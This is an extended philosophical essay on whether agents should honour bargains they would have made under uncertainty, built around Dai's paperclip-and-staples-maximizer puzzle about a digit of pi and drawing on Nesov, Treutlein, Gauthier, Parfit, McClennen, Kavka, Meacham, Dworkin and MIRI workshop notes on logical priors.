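Nesov's case for keeping control began by explaining why an agent should pay in the ordinary mugging. Committing in advance would work, but an agent cannot always do so early enough, and it would have to plan for everything that might happen. An updateless agent does not need a prior commitment. It can ask what strategy it and its counterpart in the other branch would choose together if they set aside whatever only one of them knows. Each then applies that strategy to its own situation. In the mugging, the agent sets aside only the result of the toss, because its counterpart saw the other side of the coin.

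Nesov argued that the digit of pi is different because both agents can calculate it. They can use any knowledge they share, even if they did not have it when they might have made a commitment. Both know the digit is odd, so their common strategy should concern only the universe that exists. The staples maximizer has nothing to offer there, and the paperclip maximizer should keep everything.

This assumes that the two agents would get the same result. In the universe the staples maximizer has in mind, the digit is even and every correct calculation shows this. Nesov soon raised this point himself, suggesting that the problem might involve four agents: a possible winner and loser, and an impossible winner and loser. The digit is not common knowledge among the four, so they would have to set it aside as well. The shared-knowledge argument therefore works only if one has already decided to exclude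 the impossible pair.

Nesov excluded them because an agent that calculates a digit learns which worlds are possible, whereas one that sees a coin land tails learns only which possible world it is in, and may still care about the others. On this view, the other universe in Dai's puzzle does not exist, so it can't be one where the agent was unlucky. A commenter agreed that an agent that cared about impossible worlds would hand over control, but felt that this whole way of thinking was unconnected with reality.

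Another commenter saw no deep difference between the two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and an agent can open it as soon as it solves a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents feels the same to the agent as not knowing the solution. Nesov's original mugging also makes his distinction harder to rely on. He stipulated a deterministic coin that lands tails practically everywhere, so the $10,000 is about as absent from reality as the even digit. Someone who would pay in that case cannot refuse Dai's exchange simply because the better outcome does not exist. They would have to show that it matters whether physics or arithmetic ruled it out, an intuition Nesov had called false in his 2009 post.

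The simplest reason for keeping control is that the staples maximizer can give nothing in return. Nesov explained this in terms of a winner, which gets control, and a loser, which does not. The prize of 10²⁰ paperclips or staples can go only to the loser, and only the winner can provide it. An agent that does not know whether it will win has a reason to cooperate. Once it knows that it has won, it cannot receive the prize, and the loser cannot pressure it. Nesov briefly thought that this settled the matter.

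But under this explanation, learning the digit leaves an agent worse off whatever the digit is. Before either agent knows the digit, cooperation is worth 5 × 10¹⁹ to each of them. An agent that learns it has won can get only 10¹⁰, and one that learns it has lost gets nothing. Nesov thought that this could not be right and that there ought to be some way to obtain the 10²⁰.

A symmetrical version of the mugging presents the same difficulty with smaller numbers. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that ignores what would have happened always ends up with nothing, while one that considers it always ends up with $9,900. The second agent arguably has an ordinary reason to pay, because if it knows that it will decide the same way after heads and after tails, paying now gets it the $10,000.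 Omega can make that less obvious by asking for $200 after tails and $100 after heads.

The symmetrical version strongly supports updateless reasoning in general, but the paperclip maximizer is in a worse position. An agent that pays in the symmetrical mugging does receive the money, while the paperclip maximizer would give up all its paperclips and receive nothing in the only universe there is. Knowledge does the same kind of harm when a perfect forecast stops the two fishing villages from insuring each other. That harm explains why both villages might wish they were the kind that gave fish anyway, but it doesn't show that the village with full nets owes its neighbour any.

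Nesov changed his mind several times during the exchange. He finally told Dai that he was confused and no longer knew how to decide in problems like this. Dai replied that he was in a similar state. Three years earlier, Nesov had written that he had gone back and forth on whether a human should pay in the mugging.

### Would the staples maximizer have done the same?

In counterfactual mugging, Omega rewards an agent that would have paid, but in Dai's puzzle the reward depends on another agent, which would have had its own reasons for keeping control. So even someone who thinks an agent should honor the deals it would have made has to ask whether these two agents would have made one.

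Before the digit is known, the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A policy of handing over control costs the paperclip maximizer half of 10¹⁰ paperclips in expectation, whatever the staples maximizer would do. It brings a benefit only if it makes the staples maximizer more likely to follow the same policy. Let *a* be the probability that the staples maximizer would hand over control if the paperclip maximizer would, and let *b* be the probability that it would do so if the paperclip maximizer would not. Handing over control is the better policy if

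½(*a* − *b*) × 10²⁰ > ½ × 10¹⁰,

so *a* must exceed *b* by more than one in ten billion. If the staples maximizer would be generous in any case, *a* and *b* are equal, and the paperclip maximizer does better by keeping control.

This condition looks easy to meet because the stakes are enormous. In the mugging with money, *a* has to exceed *b* by more than a hundredth, so a predictor that was right 51% of the time would be good enough. If an exchange only doubled what each side could get, the difference would have to be more than a half.

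The staples maximizer's request is not evidence that it would have reciprocated, because now that it has lost, it would make the same request even if it would never have given up a universe of its own. One commenter asked whether the paperclip maximizer knows what the other agent would have done. Another replied that the puzzle implies it does, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. The agents could have this knowledge for one of three reasons.

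The most direct reason to act on a deal that was never made is that both agents use the same decision procedure. Two copies of a program in mirror-image situations will do the same thing, so each can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. One commenter said that in this case the staples maximizer would not have to ask, because the paperclip maximizer should give up control as soon as it learns that the universe can produce more staples than paperclips, whether or not Omega was involved. The same commenter would not have accepted the proposal from a human, because nobody can be sure that another person decides in the same way. The agents in the puzzle also have different goals, so their programs cannot be identical and can share at most the part that turns goals and beliefs into choices.

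The agents might also be able to read each other's code. The staples maximizer is present, so the paperclip maximizer could examine its program and work out whether it would have handed over control. But reading a program doesn't always reveal what it will do, and here the paperclip maximizer has to work out what the staples maximizer would have done if the digit had been even, which raises the problem of impossible cases again. Also, once the staples maximizer knows that it has lost, it can rewrite itself to look cooperative without giving anything up, so its code is good evidence only if it dates from before the agent knew the digit.

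The remaining possibility is that the puzzle is one of many similar cases. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that there may be a vast number of universes in which agents face choices like this one, with the roles reversed in about half of them. If the paperclip maximizer hands over its universe, staples maximizers elsewhere that reason the same way will hand over theirs, and this will produce a great many real paperclips.

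Unlike the staples maximizer's argument, this one appeals to an exchange with agents that exist, and it does not require anyone to care about impossible worlds. Nesov accepted it within limits. He thought cooperating was right only to the extent that one could not isolate the thought experiment from other instances of it, and that in that case one should restate the puzzle to include them.

The answer also depends on how Omega picks its digits. If it always uses the millionth digit, the paperclip maximizer wins every time and no staples maximizer has a universe to give away. One commenter suggested that the agent should cooperate if Omega chooses the position of the digit at random. If Omega searched for an odd digit, the answer depends on why it wanted one.

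### Cooperation between agents who never meet

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) worked out when such an exchange benefits its participants. The players live in universes that cannot affect each other. They have different values, and each cares about what happens in every universe, not just its own. They cannot communicate or enforce anything, but one player's decision is evidence about what similar players decide.

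One of Treutlein's examples has two kinds of player with different values. Each player knows its own kind but thinks that any other player is equally likely to be of either kind. A player can cooperate, which produces 2 units of utility for each kind, or be selfish, which produces 3 for its own kind and none for the other. The table shows each player's expected utility if they all make the same choice.

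| Number of other players | All cooperate | All are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With only one other player, cooperating leads to a loss on average, even if both are certain to decide alike. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit of its own. The other player's cooperation loses it another unit if they have the same values, or gains it 2 if their values differ. Each other player therefore adds half a unit on average, so cooperating produces a net gain only with more than two others.

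Dai's puzzle fits the same pattern. Suppose all the agents decide alike, and there are *m* other paperclip maximizers in the same position and *k* staples maximizers in the reverse position. If they all hand over control, the paperclip maximizers together gain *k* × 10²⁰ paperclips and lose (1 + *m*) × 10¹⁰. The exchange is worthwhile if there is more than one staples maximizer in control for every ten billion paperclip maximizers, but an agent that cares only about the paperclips in its own universe gains nothing from it.

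Most exchanges offer much smaller gains, which shrink quickly if the players think that few others have different values. Treutlein also considers players who divide their resources between two goals with diminishing returns. If returns grow with the square root of the resources spent and there are many players, split evenly between the two sets of values, each gains about 41% from cooperating. If each player thinks that only a quarter of the others have different values, the gain is about 5%. The gain falls more slowly with logarithmic returns.

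The players' decisions also have to be linked. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player makes the best choice given what that choice would indicate about the others' choices. Universal cooperation can be such an equilibrium if everyone gains from it. But if the decisions are independent, the only equilibria are those in which no player could do better by changing its own action alone, which in this model means everyone serves only their own values.

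A player will usually be unsure how many of the others decide as it does. If it thinks each of them is equally likely to do so, a large number of players can make up for a low probability. In the example with 2 and 3 units, a 1% chance is enough if there are more than 200 others. But players with the same values may well be more likely to reason in the same way. Suppose a player is certain that those who share its values will decide as it does, but gives the rest only a 40% chance of doing so. Each additional player then makes cooperation less attractive on average, because the expected loss from players who share its values outweighs the expected gain from the rest, so cooperation isn't worthwhile however many players there are.

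Treutlein shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but universal selfishness is also one, so the model does not predict which the players will reach. The model also takes the link between their decisions as given. Treutlein doubts that one can neatly separate estimating what others would do from choosing what to do, because each player is trying to predict others who are trying to predict it.

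In the model, players make a single decision about cooperation and do not revise it when they learn more about their situation. Treutlein considers this reasonable if they can commit, or if they never learn enough to change their minds. The paperclip maximizer made no commitment, and it has just learned the digit. It could still expect to gain if it believed that staples maximizers elsewhere had won their own universes. If it learned that Omega had made only one universe, it would expect nothing from them.

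## Whether the past benefit of a plan is a reason to carry it out

If the paperclip maximizer had agreed to an exchange before it knew the digit, it would still have to decide whether to keep its word once doing so brought it nothing. Most examples in the philosophical debate about such decisions concern plans that somebody actually adopted. If those plans stop giving an agent a reason to carry them out once their benefit is past, a plan that nobody adopted is unlikely to give one.

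### A disposition to keep fair bargains

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known argument for keeping such plans. Economists usually take a rational person to be one who maximizes their own utility. In *Morals by agreement* (1992, first published 1986), Gauthier asks how such a person could rationally accept any moral limit on pursuing their own interests. He argues that when everyone maximizes directly, everyone can end up worse off than under some available alternative. A rational person would therefore become what he calls a constrained maximizer, someone disposed to do their part in a joint policy even when breaking it would serve their interests better.

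Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only with people they expect to cooperate too, only if they expect to do better than if nobody cooperated, and only if the outcome is close to fair and efficient. Otherwise, they maximize their own utility directly.

It would be even better to look like a constrained maximizer and cheat. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their real disposition imperfectly but better than chance. Suppose that people meet in pairs and get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 1 and the victim 0. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximizers, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that one of them falls for a cheat. A constrained maximizer then expects

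1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3,

and a cheat expects 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. The constrained maximizer does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above eleven.

This shows only that the disposition can be worth having. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that Gauthier's case for the disposition is logically independent of his account of which bargains are fair, so one can assess it separately. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), no part of Gauthier's programme has met with more scepticism than the idea that self-interested agents would choose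 a disposition that constrains their later choices. Gauthier also never specified how they would choose it.

### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit accepted that a disposition can be worth acquiring but denied that this makes acting on it rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing this, realises that threats will no longer work. Taking the drug was rational, but while its effects last, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber is already convinced, so the burning achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, the burning is still rational because it results from an advantageous disposition.

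Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He explains that the man benefits from being insane, not from the burning, which is only an unwelcome side effect. Similarly, a trustworthy person gains other people's cooperation by being trustworthy when they make the agreement, and having to keep it later is an unwelcome side effect.

Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to the original form of Gauthier's argument, which used the ordinary self-interest theory to recommend adopting a different theory of rationality. If the self-interest theory is true, the different theory is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the other one. A belief can be useful without being true, as Gauthier admitted when he imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality.

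Another of Parfit's cases led Gauthier to change his position. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores all threats, because that is his best chance of staying free. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but he later decided that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has made their lives worse.

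### Gauthier's later test

Gauthier (1994) develops this change of mind in *Assure and Threaten* through an example adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would gain by helping each other. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and move to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter to him. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour can see this and won't help without a sincere assurance that the farmer will help in return. The farmer cannot give that assurance if he expects that keeping it will be irrational.

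Gauthier proposes that when the time comes to help, the farmer should compare keeping his word with never having made a commitment. If keeping it leaves him at least as well off, he should keep it. If not, the assurance has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him. Here he should help, because two shared harvests are better for him than harvesting alone.

An agent deciding whether to keep his word should compare keeping it with having made no commitment at all, even if he could have made a better one. Someone who promised $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50 still has to pay, provided the object is worth $100 to them. Nobody would sell to a buyer who felt free to back out of any deal that the buyer could have improved on.

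Gauthier then adds a gamble. Before the farmer has to return the help, chance determines how much utility he would lose by returning it. The table gives both farmers' utilities.

| What happens | Neighbour | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 9 | 5 |
| Both help, after a good draw (80%) | 10 | 8 |
| Both help, after a bad draw (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| Only the neighbour helps | 0 | 10 |

If the farmer promises to help whatever happens, the neighbour gets 10 and the farmer expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so both do better than if neither helps. If he promises to help only after a good draw, the neighbour expects 8 and refuses, so the farmer has to promise unconditionally. But after a bad draw, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, and he would have had 5 without it. Keeping it therefore fails Gauthier's test, and he should not help. Both farmers can foresee this, so he cannot sincerely promise, and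 they end up with 9 and 5.

In his earlier work, Gauthier said that the loser should look back at the original calculation and, if it was sound, do what it required. He gave this up because the loser has learned that the plan failed to serve his aim, and it is hard to see how ignoring this could serve that aim. His earlier view would also require people to carry out threats that had failed. Suppose a farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless his neighbour helps maintain it, and the neighbour refuses. Carrying out the threat is then worse for the farmer than maintaining the lane alone, which is what he would have done if he had never made the threat.

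The early agreements in previous sections are gambles of the same kind. In the example with states A and B, agent 2 gets nothing in state A if it keeps the agreement, and would have got half a unit without it. The village with full nets would have kept all its fish without its agreement. Both agreements fail the test, as would an exchange signed by a paperclip maximizer. Gauthier's later test therefore supports exchanges in which each side has already benefited by the time it has to give something up. It does not support insurance, because the party that has to give something up had only a chance of benefiting and did not benefit.

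### Policies that cover many gambles

Gauthier tried to avoid some of this result by applying the test to policies. Suppose that the farmer stays and makes the same promise every year, each time to a different neighbour who knows nothing of his past conduct. Compared with harvesting alone, he gains 3 in a good year and loses 5 in a bad one, an average gain of 1.4 a year. After two good years and a bad one, he is still 1 better off than without the policy, so he should keep his promise in the bad year. Expected gains also count. If the first year is bad but at least four more will follow, the policy is still worth having, because the expected gain over four years is 5.6, which is more than the 5 he loses in the first.

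This would justify carrying out the agreement between the fishing villages if they faced similar risks every autumn, but not an agreement under which one side could lose more than it would ever gain from all its other agreements. Gauthier discusses "apocalyptic" threats, which would be ruinous to carry out, and concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make them even if they would almost certainly work. An agent that stakes a whole universe on one digit is in much the same position.

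Parfit's desert island case is a problem for policies too. Suppose ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has been worth having overall, even if it now kills him. He should still hand over the coconut, because nothing he does now can take away the years he has already gained. The farmer can reason the same way after two good years and a bad one, since he keeps his past gains even if he breaks his promise.

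Gauthier wanted an account of reasons on which people who follow them can expect their lives to go as well as possible, but he admitted that he had not fully succeeded. What looks best before a gamble may look disastrous after it, and he concluded that no account of reasons can give the best result from both points of view.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen gave priority to the earlier point of view. He contrasted two ways of handling a plan that the chooser will later want to abandon. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what they will want at each stage and considers only plans they will then be willing to follow. A "resolute" chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, as long as events unfold as expected.

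In the farmer's gamble, the sophisticated chooser knows that he would not help after a bad draw, so he promises nothing and gets 5. The resolute chooser promises to help, does so whatever happens, and has an expected payoff of 6.4. McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that it does better by the agent's own standards. The two farmers have the same aims and beliefs, but the sophisticated one cannot get the neighbour's help because of how he expects to choose.

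McClennen also rejected a principle most decision theorists accept, that one should assess each choice as if the situation began there. On his view, a resolute agent assesses a later choice as part of the plan it belongs to. After a bad draw, helping is part of the best plan the farmer could have followed, although it would be a poor choice if he were starting from scratch.

This disagreement is hard to settle because the advantage of 1.4 exists only before the draw. A farmer who has had a bad draw can see that resolute farmers do better on average and that he is not one of those who did. Keeping his word will not raise the average either, since the draw has already happened. A defender of resolute choice can reply that an agent who reopens the question after every piece of bad news cannot benefit from any plan that involves risk. This is correct and explains why people would want to be resolute,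 but Parfit likewise accepted that the man who took the drug had reason to take it.

### The toxin puzzle

Some philosophers doubt that an agent can adopt a plan of this kind at all. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether the person has the intention, and if so, the money will be in the bank by morning. After that, the person is free not to drink.

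In Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone is offered a million dollars to intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make them ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention and arrives before the time to drink. Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But they know they will have no reason to drink once they have the money, and someone who plans to change their mind tomorrow does not intend today to drink. The contract also forbids workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to shoot them if they don't drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit them. Reasons for acting limit what someone can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

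If Kavka is right, the farmer faces the same obstacle even when he doesn't have to gamble. The fishing villages can get around it by signing a contract with penalties, and Anna and Ben can build a machine that will carry out their bargain. Agents with no outside means of enforcement may be unable to make the early agreement, however much they want to.

Gauthier thought that one should drink the toxin. Someone who drinks it ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, and is better off than someone who never formed the intention. A person who understands this can form the intention and collect the money. He adds that it would clearly be worth spending a night tied to a couch, with a timed device to pour the toxin down one's throat, if that convinced the donor, but that deciding to drink would achieve the same result with less discomfort. His opponents can agree that deciding would work,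 if they could do it, and still see no reason to drink after they have been paid.

Michael Bratman also disagreed with Gauthier about the toxin, but he gave plans a large role in rational life. People have too little time to reconsider every decision, and they can coordinate with others and with their own future selves only if their plans are fairly stable. In a 1998 essay he proposed a limit on when an agent has reason to keep to a plan, based on how they would feel at the end of it. Suppose someone decides to have one glass of wine with dinner so that they can read afterwards, and then wants a second. They have a reason to keep to the plan, because later that evening they would be glad they had and would regret giving in. Someone who drank the toxin would later wish they had not, because they would have had the money anyway.

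The loser of a gamble fares no better under Bratman's condition. If the village with full nets does not care what others think, it will wish in winter that it had kept the fish. Bratman's defence of plans works best when a passing desire threatens an aim the agent will still have later. The village has had no such change of desire. It wanted as many fish as possible all along and has only learned how many it caught.

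### Following a plan one never made

Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman all discuss plans that an agent has actually adopted. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, does not require the agent to have adopted the plan. He begins with a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking one more makes no difference to whether the total is infinite, so each piece is worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with −9.

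If Eve could bind herself irrevocably, she could commit to taking only the first hundred pieces. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne therefore blamed her expulsion on her inability to bind herself rather than on standard decision theory. Meacham objects that the ability to bind herself would give Eve an additional option, and so a different decision. Being able to do well in that decision would not help her in the one she actually faces.

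Binding, in this sense, is something an agent does, which is different from having enough willpower to carry out a plan. An agent who judges every act by standard decision theory gains nothing from unlimited willpower, because she would have to stop judging every act that way to carry out a plan that violates the theory.

Meacham instead describes a rule that tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It ranks complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision she might face, by

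CoEU(*S*) = Σ *c*₀(*w* : *S*) *u*₀(*w*),

where *u*₀(*w*) is the utility that she initially assigned to the possible world *w*, and *c*₀(*w* : *S*) is how likely she initially thought *w* was if she followed strategy *S*. At each decision, she performs the act that the highest-ranked strategy prescribes for someone in her situation. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. It lets Eve stop after a finite number of pieces, although she has never made a plan, and it requires no special willpower. It also takes new information into account, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different information, but what she learns does not change how she ranks the strategies.

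Cohesive decision theory is close to the updateless reasoning in the previous section. Under it, an agent who initially thought the coin in the counterfactual mugging was fair should pay, even if she had never thought about such a case before. The table applies the main views to three decisions, leaving aside reputation and any moral duty to keep promises.

| View | Drink the toxin once the money has arrived? | Return help after a bad draw, having promised? | Share fish if the villages never agreed to? |
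|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka and Parfit | No | No | No |
| Bratman | No | No | No |
| Gauthier's later test, for a single case | Yes | No | No |
| McClennen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meacham's cohesive theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sharing was part of the best strategy |

The last entry is conditional because sharing is part of the best strategy only if one village's policy affects the other's or is evidence of what the other's policy is. The same condition applies to Dai's two agents.

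Some people object that an agent should choose what seems reasonable by her current beliefs. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever maximizes expected utility now, since that is the principle in dispute. He thinks we should choose between the theories by seeing which gives the intuitively right answers. Eve's case supports his rule, but many people find it absurd to pay the counterfactual mugger, which counts against his rule by his own standard. Eve, unlike the loser of a gamble, enjoys the benefit of the strategy she follows.

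### An agreement that nobody made

In 1973, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. He was responding to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is worth much more. A would-be buyer cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that Dworkin would have accepted that price on Monday.

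The village with full nets can make the same argument to its neighbour. In spring it would have agreed to pool the catch because it did not know what the catch would be. But it never agreed, and now that it knows, it no longer favours pooling.

Appealing to what someone would have agreed to can also justify too much. Almost anyone would agree to drink Kavka's toxin for a million dollars, but people whom no billionaire has approached have no reason to drink it. The staples maximizer therefore needs to explain why this imaginary deal matters. It can point out that Omega did use the digit to decide who would get a universe, whereas no billionaire made these people an offer. An updateless agent would make a similar distinction by giving little weight to offers it had always thought unlikely. These distinctions narrow down the deals that might count, but they do not explain why an agent who judges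 acts by their present results should honour any of them.

A common reply to Dworkin treats the imagined bargain as evidence of fairness, and he accepted a version of it himself. Suppose poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. It is reasonable to tell him that he would have agreed to abandon such hands if anyone had raised the matter before the game. This is a way of pointing out that the rule is so obviously fair that only someone with a stake in the current hand would oppose it. The imagined agreement helps people recognise that the rule is fair, but the rule's fairness, rather than the agreement, gives the player a reason to give up his hand.

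If the two villages faced similar risks, the fact that both would have agreed to pool the catch is some evidence that sharing is fair. Villagers who care about fairness then have a reason to share, although others might think a village that passed up the chance to insure itself should bear the loss. A paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips, so proof that an exchange would have been fair gives it no reason to make one.

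Gauthier needs to answer this question too, because *Morals by agreement* derives its principles from a bargain that never took place. He later said that living by principles people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This will appeal to people who want to live in such a society, but not to the agents he had hoped to persuade, who care only about their own utility.

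An agent with no concern for fairness can treat the imagined bargain only as evidence of what is advantageous. The paperclip maximizer can agree that an exchange was advantageous before anyone knew the digit, but it has a reason to act only if it can still obtain some advantage. For example, honouring bargains it never made might lead others to trust it later, or its choice might be evidence that similar agents elsewhere are handing over universes of their own.

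The agent could also adopt a rule like Meacham's from now on. Given its present beliefs, this would be worthwhile for digits it has not yet calculated, because it may be the one that benefits, but not for the digit it already knows.

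## How much to disregard when imagining the earlier bargain

A rule like Meacham's ranks strategies by the probabilities an agent had at the start, so anyone who adopts it has to decide which moment counts as the start. Dai raised this difficulty in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. He asked whether, if the paperclip maximizer should honour the deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit of pi, it should also honour a deal it would have made before it knew the first digit, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

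The last of these is easy to exclude, because an agent that set aside 1 + 1 = 2 could not add up the paperclips to compare two deals. It could set aside a distant digit of pi and still reason as before. But many states of partial ignorance lie between these two, and the agent could choose freely among them only if they all led to the same act.

### One state, several debts

How much the agents disregard matters, as the example of states A and B shows. In A, they can divide a prize worth 10 units to agent 1 or 1 unit to agent 2. In B, the prize is worth 1 unit to agent 1 or 10 units to agent 2. Suppose the state is A and the agents want to act on the bargain they would have made in advance under Nash's rule, with each getting nothing if they failed to agree. Let *p* be the probability they gave to A in this imaginary bargain.

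If agent 2 gets all of B and a share *s* of A, the expected utilities are

10*p*(1 − *s*) for agent 1 and 10(1 − *p*) + *ps* for agent 2.

The product of the two is largest when

*s* = (11*p* − 10)/(2*p*).

This is negative if *p* is below 10/11. Agent 2 cannot get less than nothing in A, so its share is then zero.

| Probability of A in the imagined bargain | Agent 2's share of A | Utilities in A |
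|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 90% | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 95% | 24% | (7.6, 0.24) |
| 99% | 45% | (5.5, 0.45) |
| 100% | 50% | (5, 0.5) |

At even odds, agent 2 gives up A in return for a good chance of getting all of B. As B becomes less likely, that chance is worth less, so under Nash's rule agent 2 also gets a share of A.

Suppose the agents thought A and B equally likely in spring, thought A 95% likely in summer, and were certain of A by autumn. Agent 2 can claim nothing under the bargain they would have made in spring, about a quarter of A under the summer bargain, and half of A under the autumn bargain. Even if the agents agree that they should act on the deal they would have made, they may still not know what either of them owes, because that depends on when they imagine making it.

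The problem remains if an agent who refuses the early deal can still bargain later. With late bargaining as the disagreement point, agent 2's share stays at zero until *p* reaches about 83%, is about 37% when *p* is 95%, and still ends at half.

Dai's puzzle is much less sensitive. If the paperclip maximizer can divide its universe between the two products, then under Nash's rule it should hand over everything when the even digit had a probability above about two in ten billion, half the universe at one in ten billion, and nothing at zero. Almost any doubt about the digit is enough to require handing over everything, so the dispute is about whether the agent has to imagine any doubt at all.

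Some rules give the same answer from every standpoint. If the agents add up their utilities, agent 1 takes all of A whatever *p* was, as one would expect from Myerson's result about linear rules. But they then have to agree on how to compare their utilities, which is no easier than agreeing on *p*.

The standpoint can also make no difference when a party's memory is limited. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the party who responds to offers cannot tell how far the negotiation has gone, like a driver who does not know which junction she has reached. The paper proves that the equilibria are the same whether this party commits beforehand to a probability of accepting the other side's preferred offer or chooses what looks best each time it has to respond. This result does not help the paperclip maximizer, which already knows the digit.

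### The last chance to deal, and the knowledge both sides share

One natural limit is to go back only to the last moment before the facts came out when the two agents could have dealt with each other. A bargain then was at least a real opportunity that they missed. Dai's original story contains no such moment, so the paperclip maximizer keeps its universe. In the version where Omega describes the set-up earlier, the paperclip maximizer would have to hand its universe over if an offer from Omega counts as a chance to deal with the staples maximizer. The players in Treutlein's model live in universes that cannot affect each other, so they never have a chance to deal. By this standard they owe each other nothing, although each may expect to gain by cooperating.

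Two agents' last chance to make a deal often depends on accidents that have little to do with the bargain. Two fishing villages with a telephone could have agreed at any time before the boats came back, while two that meet only at a spring market could not have agreed after it closed. If a fairly reliable forecast of the catch came out in summer, the first pair would have to imagine bargaining with the forecast and the second pair without it. The amount of fish one village owes the other might then differ between the pairs, even if their catches were identical.

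Nesov's approach bases the imagined bargain on what the agents now know in common, instead of placing it at their last chance to make a deal. In its most general form, all updateless agents use only what they could establish by pure inference, which he assumed they share. They settle on one global strategy, and each applies it to its own observations.

Nesov concluded from this that the paperclip maximizer should keep its universe, since both agents can calculate the digit. The same reasoning would make agent 2's share in state A depend on how the state was selected. If a coin selected it, the agents in A and their counterparts in B have everything in common except the result, so they should imagine bargaining at even odds, and agent 2 gets nothing. If a digit of pi selected it, they also have the result in common, and agent 2 gets half.

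It is odd that the source of the uncertainty should matter so much, since it changes neither the prizes nor what the agents once believed. The agents' computing power would matter too. An agent that couldn't calculate the digit and had only Omega's word for it might have to treat it like a coin flip and give up its universe, while the same agent with a faster computer could keep everything.

### The agent's creation

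A commenter under Dai's post suggested going back to the first moment when someone could make the most general commitment about what the agent would do. For an AI, this means using what the programmer knew at that moment. If the programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI may treat only the millionth as uncertain. This ends Dai's regress, because nobody who was unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 could have written the program. Under this rule, a paperclip maximizer would have to hand over its universe if its programmer had not known the digit.

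The participants in the 2013 MIRI workshop tried to turn this idea into an algorithm. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the agent inherits its creators' "logical prior", which represents their uncertainty about mathematics they could not work out. The agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi. But if somebody offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit first.

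A logical prior has to give some weight to false theories, such as ordinary arithmetic combined with a wrong claim about the billionth digit of pi. The agent needs some way to keep the contradiction in such a theory from implying every conclusion. The participants first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. They gave this up because they could reach a point where neither an axiom nor its denial would pass the check.

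In their final version, the agent samples random proofs in each theory, with probabilities that depend on proof length, and discards the invalid ones. It then looks at the proofs that derive some amount of utility from a given choice. The probability of a particular amount is the chance that one of these proofs, picked at random, derives that amount. This keeps the probabilities coherent even if the theory contains a hidden contradiction.

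One more change was necessary, because an agent that gave equal weight to both possible digits would accept a good bet without calculating the digit first. The workshop's agent therefore chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an answer. For an ordinary bet, it can choose a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly. The notes describe this attempt as successful, but they give an outline, not a full proof. Somebody also still has to decide how much weight each false theory gets.

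This standpoint makes an agent's obligations depend on facts about its programmer that seem irrelevant. Two AIs could have the same goals and abilities but different obligations because one programmer happened to own a table of the first million digits of pi. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* expected that one could construct cases where two updateless agents fail to coordinate only because each fixed its priorities at an arbitrary moment.

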